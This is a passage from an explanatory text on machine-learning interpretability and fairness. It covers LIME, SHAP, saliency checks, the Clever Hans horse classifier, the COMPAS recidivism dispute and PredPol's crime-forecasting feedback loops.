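An analyst can repair the asthma problem by setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. As with the time of day in the kidney model, this may not remove the whole effect, because related features such as wheezing may account for part of it. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves describe correlations, and that some curves would change if an analyst added or removed a feature and retrained the model.

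*InterpretML* (2019) introduced a widely available version called the Explainable Boosting Machine. The program fits a very small decision tree to one feature, uses it to correct the current predictions slightly, and moves on to the next feature. It repeats this cycle many times, and the small trees for each feature add up to that feature's curve. It then looks for pairs of features worth adding. Amsterdam chose this type of model for Smart Check, its tool for selecting welfare applications to investigate.

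### LIME and SHAP

Many institutions already have models that nobody can interpret. Researchers have developed methods that explain such a model's predictions after training, and the best known are LIME and SHAP.

LIME explains one prediction at a time. Suppose the county's model gives a man a score of 50 percent. LIME makes many altered copies of his record, with more arrests, fewer arrests or a different age, and runs them all through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they might show, for instance, that one more arrest would add about four points for someone like him.

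LIME generates the copies randomly, so running it twice can give different explanations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable in its comparison. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that LIME is especially unreliable for minority groups with unusual combinations of features, because the model had few similar records to learn from. This limits LIME's use in finding bias against those groups.

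SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. Here the features share out the difference between the man's score and the average score. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the share of feature i as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

In this formula, d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the average score when we know only the features in S and fill in the others from background records. The second bracket is the change in that average when we also learn feature i. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

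Suppose the county's model uses only two features, earlier arrests and age, and gives these averages for the man:

| What we know about him | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| His arrests | 25 |
| His age | 15 |
| Both | 50 |

If we learn about his arrests first, the score rises by 15 points, from 10 to 25. If we learn his age first, the arrests then add 35 points, from 15 to 50. SHAP weights the two orders equally, so the share for arrests is the average, 25 points. Age adds 5 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its share is 15. The starting score and the two shares add up to the final score (10 + 25 + 15 = 50). Separately, though, arrests would add only 15 points and age only 5. The other 20 points appear only when the model has both facts. SHAP splits those 20 points equally between arrests and age, but the explanation doesn't show the split.

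A model with d features has 2ᵈ possible sets of features. That is too many to work through unless d is small, so SHAP software usually samples the sets or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

### Two correct explanations of the same prediction

Versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in unknown features. In a hypothetical case, the county's model ignores postcode and uses only earlier arrests. Everyone with many arrests lives in one postcode, and nobody else lives there. The average score is 10 percent, and the man, who has many arrests, again gets 50 percent.

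One version fills in his arrests from people in the whole county, regardless of his postcode. Learning his postcode then doesn't change the score, so arrests get all 40 points and postcode gets none. Another version fills in his arrests only from people who share his postcode, all of whom have many arrests. Knowing his postcode is then enough to raise the score to 50, so arrests and postcode get 20 points each. An auditor who asks whether the model uses postcode would get opposite answers from the two versions, although both calculations are correct. The first version describes the model, and the second also reflects correlations in the data.

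Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found similar disagreements in real use when they compared eight versions of SHAP on the same models and data, including a set of actual financial transactions. Some versions ranked the features in much the same order, but others, such as one that replaces every unknown feature with zero, ranked them differently. An agency that reports "the SHAP values" should therefore also report which version it used.

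### The horse classifier

The best-known success of explanation methods involves photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models that recognised objects in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on the usual test. The researchers used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the model, dividing its score among the inputs at each step until every pixel has a share. They displayed the shares as a heatmap.

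The heatmap for one model, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. The heatmap for the other, an older type of image classifier, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's tag. Nobody had noticed that the tags appeared mainly on horse pictures. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older model's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model classified the picture as a horse instead of a car.

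Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

People can't look through thousands of heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups heatmaps with similar patterns. Using it, they found a fault in the neural network that they had missed when looking through the heatmaps themselves. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding this produced in pictures of the sky.

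### Checking the explanations

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks for methods that highlight parts of an image. The first replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, usually one layer at a time. This destroys what the model has learned, so a heatmap that explains the model should change a great deal. The second trains a new model on images with shuffled labels. That model can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its heatmaps should also differ from the original model's.

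Two methods passed both checks, including the simplest, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Two others, guided backpropagation and a variant of it, failed. Their heatmaps barely changed when the weights became random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Some methods had mixed results, with the outline of a bird still visible after the researchers had randomised several layers, although the calculated effects had changed direction.

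*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the images used. When pictures contained two objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. A failed check is therefore good evidence against using a method on similar images, but it doesn't show that the method is useless for all images.

In certain networks, one of the methods with mixed results is mathematically equivalent to a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The horse finding is convincing mainly because Lapuschkin and colleagues also altered the photographs. They confirmed what they suspected from the heatmap by pasting in the tag.

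### Do explanations help people find faults?

Most auditors, like the horse researchers, don't know in advance what they will find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in that situation. They trained faulty models to rely on an irrelevant sign, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of children's hands. They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model for identifying dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before.

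Participants who didn't know what fault to look for gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people warier, but not enough to reject the models. Among participants who had been warned about possible faults, only those using one method gave a median rating as low as 2. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so users need to suspect a particular concept before they can test for it.

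The heatmaps also often highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it. When the irrelevant sign was a blurred background, the heatmaps were poor at revealing it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the conclusion and argues that some methods may detect unknown faults.

Recent work on sound recordings is more encouraging. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to recognise emotions in speech, using recordings with added coughs. Explanations of the model's decisions located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the parts of recordings that explained a model's decisions, had AI models describe them, and used a language model to identify what the descriptions had in common. This reliably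 revealed shortcuts such as relying on laughter to detect applause. The method doesn't require anyone to guess the fault in advance, but the researchers tested it on datasets they had built to contain known faults, and faults in real data may be subtler.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanation methods can reveal bias. In a small experiment in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), some methods helped people judge whether a hate-speech detector was relying on racial stereotypes. But *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that the size of a feature's contribution did not identify the hiring decisions that bias had changed. The paper's method alters the features that stand in for a protected trait and checks the effect on the decision, as the horse researchers did with the tag.

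Explanations may also fail to help people who use a model every day. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, carry out 3,735 case reviews. Some reviews came with a SHAP explanation and others had only the model's score. None of the eight versions of SHAP reliably made decisions more accurate, but three raised the odds of a reviewer reporting greater confidence by roughly 50 to 60 percent. That could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The reviewers were judging cases rather than auditing the model, so the result doesn't show that explanations are useless to auditors.

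### Readable models or explained ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks institutions should stop relying on after-the-fact explanations when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. She also argues that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes, or nearly so, when the features are meaningful facts. If many models are about equally accurate, as in the experiments on underspecification, there is a good chance that one of them is readable.

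The pneumonia results support her claim about accuracy, as does later work on lending. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which the Explainable Boosting Machine did about as well as leading opaque models. Auditors have another reason to prefer readable models. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) confirms that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated to give false explanations of what a model relies on.

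Lapuschkin and colleagues defend explaining opaque models because scientists who stick to linear models for insight may give up accuracy. They want explanations to make that sacrifice unnecessary. Their case is strongest for images and sound, because a reader would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of a single pixel. Explanation methods are also useful to outside auditors, who have to examine whatever model an agency has already bought. Auditors can use LIME and some versions of SHAP with only query access to the model.

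Readable models can also be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 terms, so for each of three patients they showed only the six that contributed most to the patient's risk. This looks much like a SHAP explanation, except that the contributions are the actual numbers the model adds up to make its prediction.

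Rudin has the better argument for tools that use a few dozen recorded facts about a person, as many police and welfare tools do. An agency that wants an opaque model for such a job should at least have to show how much accuracy it gains. Caruana (2017) went further in a talk about hospitals, saying that even a model with an AUC of 0.95 isn't safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

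The expert also has to know enough about the subject to recognize when a pattern looks wrong. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. If a police model's curve showed that people who had recently moved house were less likely to reoffend, few officers would know whether to believe it.

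## The COMPAS recidivism score: two fairness tests with opposite results

The company that sells COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret, so judges who receive a score can't see the formula behind it. Outsiders have had to evaluate the scores by comparing them with what people did afterwards. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica did this for one Florida county and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The company analysed the same records and concluded that it wasn't. Both had done the arithmetic correctly, but they could still disagree because of a mathematical limit that applies to any imperfect risk score.

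### What the score is and how courts use it

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. Agencies had used it on more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). It uses answers to 137 questions, taken from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The questions include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs (*Understanding risk with FOTRES?*).

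The software groups related answers into subscales and adds them up with weights. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, take the formula for violent reoffending from the company's documentation. With w for the weights, which the company keeps secret, it is

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

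A similar formula covers reoffending of any kind. The software then converts each raw score to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A score of 8 means that the person ranks in the eighth tenth of the reference population, counting up from the lowest, not that they have an 80 percent chance of reoffending.

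Most of the 137 answers don't affect the risk scores. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says there are six inputs and that the other questions assess needs, such as treatment. Rudin and colleagues count 26 questions in the subscales for each score, so the company is presumably counting a whole subscale as one input.

Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Other places use it for probation, parole or sentencing. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that judges in nine states were receiving risk scores of this kind at sentencing.

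A defendant in Wisconsin, one of the nine states, challenged the secrecy. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out the facts. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk COMPAS scores on all three scales and a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

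Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula. The court replied that he could check the formula's inputs. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 earlier arrests, and he was free to argue that the resulting scores were wrong. The court let judges keep consulting COMPAS, but they could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor could it be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community. The court also required sentencing reports to include warnings that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised concerns about race, and that such tools need regular updating.

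This answer only deals with wrong inputs. A defendant can correct a miscounted arrest but can't tell from the list of answers whether the formula gives arrests too much weight. Even with the warnings, a judge has to guess how far to discount a score of 8. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* argues that such secrecy can weaken the legitimacy of courts even when the algorithm is fair and more accurate than people, because citizens need evidence that an institution they depend on is competent. Loomis took his case to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear it in 2017.

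### ProPublica's test

Angwin and colleagues open their story with two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old black woman with juvenile misdemeanours on her record, received a COMPAS risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, received a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

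ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the journalists used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records. A check of 400 cases suggested that just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong. The journalists treated every medium or high score as a flag, and labeled people as recidivists if they had a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets and some other minor violations. They believed they could assess 7,214 people over that period.

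The table shows their counts for black and white defendants and the rates calculated from those counts. The miss rate is the share of re-arrested people whom the tool had not flagged.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, re-arrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not re-arrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, re-arrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not re-arrested | 990 | 1,139 |
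| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive and miss rates. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have been rated low risk.

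Northpointe emphasised precision, the share of flagged defendants who were re-arrested. This was roughly 60 percent for both black and white defendants, so a judge could read a flag the same way for both. The company's *Response to ProPublica*, published under the name equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Other critics of ProPublica's story checked calibration and found that people with the same score had similar re-arrest rates regardless of race.

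ProPublica and Northpointe both counted the same 805 black defendants whom COMPAS had flagged and police hadn't re-arrested. ProPublica divided them by the 1,795 black defendants who weren't re-arrested, which gives 45 percent. Northpointe divided them by the 2,174 black defendants whom COMPAS had flagged, which gives 37 percent, compared with 41 percent for white defendants. ProPublica's measure matters most to a defendant who isn't going to reoffend and wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway, while Northpointe's matters to a judge with a flagged defendant in court.

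The Broward scores also had a problem by Northpointe's own standard, though it got less attention. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 percent of men with high scores were re-arrested within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women with high scores. A high score therefore meant a lower risk for a woman than for a man. Northpointe sells a version of the tool for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

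### Why the tests conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. Write b for the base rate, v for precision, m for the miss rate and f for the false positive rate. Out of N people, police will re-arrest bN, and the tool flags (1 − m)bN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones, so there are (1 − m)bN × (1 − v)/v wrong flags altogether. Dividing by the (1 − b)N people who won't be re-arrested gives

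f = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The only exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, since v is then 1 and f is zero for both groups.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and a tool has 60 percent precision and a 40 percent miss rate in both.

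| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| Not re-arrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool wrongly flags more people in Group A because it has more people to flag there. Group A also has fewer people who won't be re-arrested, which raises its false positive rate further. A designer could instead hold the false positive rate at 30 percent and the miss rate at 40 percent in both groups. The tool would then wrongly flag 150 people in Group A and 210 in Group B, and its precision would be 67 percent for Group A but 46 percent for Group B. A judge who knew this would have reason to take a flag on someone from Group B less seriously.

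Putting the Broward figures for black defendants into the formula gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45 percent. With the same precision and miss rate, white defendants' lower base rate alone would have reduced their false positive rate to about 27 percent. Their actual rate was 23 percent, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in this calculation. The rest comes mainly from the higher miss rate for white defendants, because flagging fewer people produces fewer wrong flags.

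ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as flags, a threshold some critics thought was too low. When it counted only high scores, the false positive rates were 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a larger gap in relative terms. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every threshold she examined. A county could equalise the error rates by setting a different threshold for each race, but it would then be openly treating two people with the same score differently because of their race.

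### The same conflict without a threshold

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves. They set three conditions: the score should be calibrated within each group, its average among people who will be re-arrested should be the same in both groups, and its average among people who won't be re-arrested should also be the same in both groups.

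Let y be the average score of the people in a group who will be re-arrested and x the average score of those who won't. The average over the whole group is then b × y + (1 − b) × x. Calibration makes this average equal to the base rate, because every score matches the re-arrest rate among the people who get it. So

b × y + (1 − b) × x = b, and therefore x = (1 − y) × b/(1 − b).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must also be the same, unless y is 1. If y is 1, x is 0, so the tool gives everyone a score of 0 or 1 and is never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These limits apply however the scores are produced, even if a judge writes down a probability for each defendant from experience.

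### What unequal errors can cost

The proofs show that some gap is unavoidable, but the gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova imagines a policy that gives defendants with low scores one sentence and those with high scores a longer one. Among people who wouldn't have reoffended, the difference between two groups' average sentences equals the difference in their false positive rates times the difference between the two sentences. If a high score added a year to a sentence in Broward County, black defendants who weren't going to be re-arrested would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who weren't going to be re-arrested.

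No county has a policy that simple. If a high score brought help with housing or drug treatment instead of a longer sentence, a wrong flag could benefit the defendant. The same gap in error rates can therefore be a serious injustice in one use of the tool and a minor one in another.

### A mistake in ProPublica's data

ProPublica published its data, and researchers around the world used it to test new definitions of fairness. Three years passed before Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported a mistake in how the journalists had selected people.

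The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. The journalists correctly left out people scored after that date who hadn't been re-arrested, but they kept those who had. The two-year file therefore includes 998 people scored after the cut-off, all recorded as reoffenders. Removing them lowers the overall re-arrest rate from 45 to 36 percent. Precision, the share of defendants flagged by COMPAS who were re-arrested within two years, falls from 63 to 55 percent for black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants.

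The false positive rates don't change, because they are calculated only from people who weren't re-arrested. The miss rates hardly change, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds despite its mistake. Barenstein points out that Northpointe used the same faulty file for its reply and didn't notice the problem either. The corrected figures show a slightly larger gap in precision between the races, so they weaken Northpointe's case slightly more than ProPublica's.

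### Attempts to reconstruct the formula

ProPublica also used a statistical model to compare defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history who had the same outcome, and found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score. That would suggest that COMPAS treats similar people differently by race, which a gap in error rates can't show by itself.

Rudin and colleagues doubt this result because they think the model handled age badly. They tried to work out from the scores alone how COMPAS uses age. Someone with no earlier record should have the lowest possible raw score for their age, since everything else in the formula can only add points. The lower edge of a plot of raw scores against age should therefore show the effect of age alone. According to the company's documentation, that edge should be a straight line, but it bends. For general reoffending,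 it falls by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

When they subtracted this curve from the scores, the remainder didn't necessarily depend on race. ProPublica's model sorted people into three age bands. They mistakenly describe it as assuming a straight-line effect of age, but three bands are also a crude way to adjust for a score that falls so steeply with age among the young. Their reconstruction is a conjecture, because it assumes the data include people with the lowest possible score on subscales they couldn't see. Still, it is enough to make the 45 percent figure doubtful.

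They also tested a model that used only age and found it as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, presumably because the black defendants in the data were younger on average. So even a simple, public formula can produce a gap in error rates.

Rudin and colleagues looked through individual records and found many people with long criminal histories and surprisingly low scores. The cause might be typing errors, mismatched records, or answers to questions that ProPublica never obtained, and only the company could find out. These unexplained scores seem a better argument against secrecy than the dispute about race, since a mistyped answer can harm a defendant of any race.

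### Can untrained people do as well?

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, asked whether COMPAS was worth using. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, including sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. A simple formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

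equivant replied that the researchers had probably tested the two-feature formula on the data they built it from, which would exaggerate its accuracy. The company also took the result as a compliment, on the grounds that combining the judgments of many people is known to work well. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected that the experiment had made the task too easy. Participants saw only facts known to predict crime and learned after each answer whether they were right. Real judges read long files full of irrelevant detail and rarely find out what happened to the people they released.

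*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested these objections with 645 participants. Under conditions close to those of the original study, the result was almost the same, with participants 64 percent accurate and COMPAS 65 percent. But when participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested for violent crime, as only 11 percent were, they were 83 percent accurate with feedback and 60 percent without it. COMPAS was 89 percent accurate, but predicting "no" for every defendant would have been equally accurate.

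Rankings are more informative when few people reoffend. In records from a southwestern state that used a different risk tool, 9 percent of people returned to prison. Participants without feedback put 58 percent of the reoffenders in the riskier half of their rankings, compared with 74 percent for the state's tool and 80 percent for the researchers' own statistical model. These participants had 15 facts about each person instead of five. The extra facts improved the statistical model's rankings, but the participants' rankings improved little or not at all.

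So the argument for using a formula instead of unaided judgment is stronger than Dressel and Farid's main result suggests, although none of the participants in these experiments were judges. But the argument for using COMPAS in particular is weak. On the Broward data, Lin and colleagues' model was right 68 percent of the time, three percentage points more than COMPAS, using only the five facts given to participants. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of research on predicting reoffending, likewise found that simple and complex models perform about equally well.

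### How predictable are people's lives?

The fairness conflict would largely disappear if enough data made prediction nearly perfect. The best test of whether more data can do this comes from outside criminal justice. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used records of more than 4,000 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data contained nearly 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine.

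The organisers scored predictions on held-out data, using a scale where 0 meant no better than guessing the average and 1 meant perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They only slightly outperformed a simple model using four variables chosen by a researcher. A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and none of the outcomes was crime, so the result doesn't establish how accurate tools such as COMPAS could become. But it makes near-perfect prediction of re-arrest look very unlikely, because much of what happens to people depends on events after the records end. Courts will therefore have to accept that the two fairness tests conflict when groups have different re-arrest rates.

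### A biased tool, a biased label or a choice of values

The evidence that the formula itself discriminates is weak. Precision is similar for both races, and the finding that similar defendants got different scores depends on a doubtful adjustment for age. COMPAS could still discriminate, because a formula that leaves out race can use questions about work or friends as proxies for it. Rudin and colleagues couldn't check whether it does, because they had none of the data on employment, education or drug use that are used to calculate the scores.

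The label is a greater concern. Suppose that in each of two groups, 500 out of 1,000 people reoffend, and that police arrest 80 percent of the offenders in one group and 60 percent in the other. The re-arrest rates are then 40 and 30 percent. A tool that is perfectly calibrated for arrests will rate the first group as riskier, although both are equally likely to reoffend, and it will pass Northpointe's test. ProPublica's test will also measure the wrong thing, because it will count offenders who escaped arrest as people who did not reoffend.

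Dressel and Farid, quoted by Holsinger and colleagues, point out that black Americans are almost four times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for drug offences. Police probably have less discretion over arrests for murder or robbery, but ProPublica found a gap for violent crime too, with false positive rates of 38 percent for black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. None of these studies measures offending independently of the police, so they can't show how much of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

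Even with a perfect label, somebody would have to decide which errors to equalise. Tests can measure how many wrong flags and missed offenders each choice produces, but not whether it is worse to jail a harmless person or to release a dangerous one. The decision also depends on how the flag is used. Equal false positive rates seem more important when a flag can keep someone in jail, and equal precision when officials are allocating a limited number of treatment places. Northpointe in effect made this choice for Broward County by using calibrated scores and fixed bands. An elected authority should make it openly, as Amsterdam later tried to do with its welfare tool.

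### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The dispute has lasted longer than the evidence justifies. Researchers still test new methods on data about people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. Cooper and colleagues, for example, found that equally accurate models disagreed about many of these defendants. Results from those years may not hold for people arrested today because of distribution shift.

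Few researchers now expect to find a score that passes every fairness test. *Algorithmic fairness*, a recent paper on regulation, still uses COMPAS to explain why definitions of fairness matter, and reports that judges and parole boards have increasingly relied on risk scores over the past decade. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* treats bias in the historical records as something a model's builders can only partly correct. Defendants in Wisconsin, like Loomis, can still check the answers on their form but not the weights that turn those answers into a score.

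## PredPol: crime forecasts that learn from where police patrol

The arrest records behind the COMPAS dispute depend partly on where police look for crime. PredPol, a crime forecasting program, guided that search by marking small boxes on a map each day. Officers patrolled the boxes when they had time between calls, and crimes they found there could be added to the records used for the next day's map. Critics feared that this feedback loop would keep sending police to the same streets.

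*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) reports that the company behind PredPol started in 2012 and that almost sixty American cities were using the program by 2015. The program scored places rather than people, using only the type, place and time of past crimes. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, but researchers still use its published formula to study feedback loops.

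### The aftershock formula

One burglary often leads to another nearby, because burglars go back to places where they have succeeded. PredPol's formula treats this like an earthquake and its aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that police tested in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. It divides a district into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and calculates the crime rate in each box at time t as

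λ(t) = μ + Σ θ ω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

The background rate μ is high in boxes that had a lot of crime over the past year. The sum adds extra risk for each past crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the extra risk fades.

Suppose μ is 0.01 crimes a day (one every hundred days), θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or 0.018, which nearly triples the rate to 0.028. After 30 days, the same burglary adds only 0.001. A box with a background rate of 0.03 would rank higher than this one even on the day after the burglary.

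The records don't show which crimes are aftershocks, so the program must estimate it. It uses starting values for μ, θ and ω to calculate the chance that each crime was an aftershock. In the example, a second burglary one day after the first would have a 64 percent chance of being an aftershock (0.018 out of 0.028). The program then updates these values, setting θ to the share of all crimes that it attributes to earlier ones and using the remaining crimes to calculate the background rates. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

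In Los Angeles, the program did this at 4 a.m. every day, using the previous 365 days of records. It ranked the boxes and put only the top 20 on a map for each shift, even if the next box had almost the same score. In one police division, 97 percent of a day's boxes appeared again the next day, and 62 percent were on the map thirty days later. The forecasts therefore pointed mostly to places with long-standing crime problems.

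### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to show how feedback can go wrong. One police officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime found in A and a black ball for each crime found in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The officer therefore visits each district in proportion to the crimes already found there, and finds new crimes only in the district visited.

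Suppose both districts have the same crime rate, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first find makes the count two to one, so the next patrol is twice as likely to go to the district where the officer found that crime. Each district's share of patrols eventually settles, but at a random level. With this starting point every level is equally likely, so there is a 50 percent chance that one district will end with more than three quarters of the patrols.

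Starting with more old records makes the result less random but preserves any imbalance in them. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A's share of patrols will probably end up between 50 and 70 percent, even though A has no more crime than B. Further patrols don't correct the imbalance, because a district that gets 60 percent of the patrols produces about 60 percent of the new finds.

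Chapman and colleagues found something similar in a 2022 simulation using PredPol's formula, according to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026). When the crimes were scattered at random, clear hot spots formed within 48 days. They didn't form when the researchers removed the feedback.

If one district has slightly more crime than the other, the urn eventually sends the officer nowhere else. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11 percent chance on a visit to B. B has 11/21 of the crime, so it should get 52 percent of the patrols. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, B does produce 52 percent of the new finds at first. But those finds bring B more patrols, and the extra patrols bring more finds. Leaving out luck, the urn changes roughly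 like this:

| Balls for A | Balls for B | Share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,259 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 15,849 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 199,526 | 67% |

B's share keeps rising towards 100 percent, but very slowly. Reaching even the second row takes nearly 20,000 patrols, which is 54 years for one officer making one patrol a day, or just over six months for a force making 100 a day. B's share will usually change faster if the program drops old crimes from its records, as PredPol does after a year, because recent finds then make up more of those records.

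### Correcting for patrols

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to leave some of the crimes the officer finds unrecorded. When the officer finds a crime, they draw a second ball and record the crime only if that ball is the other colour.

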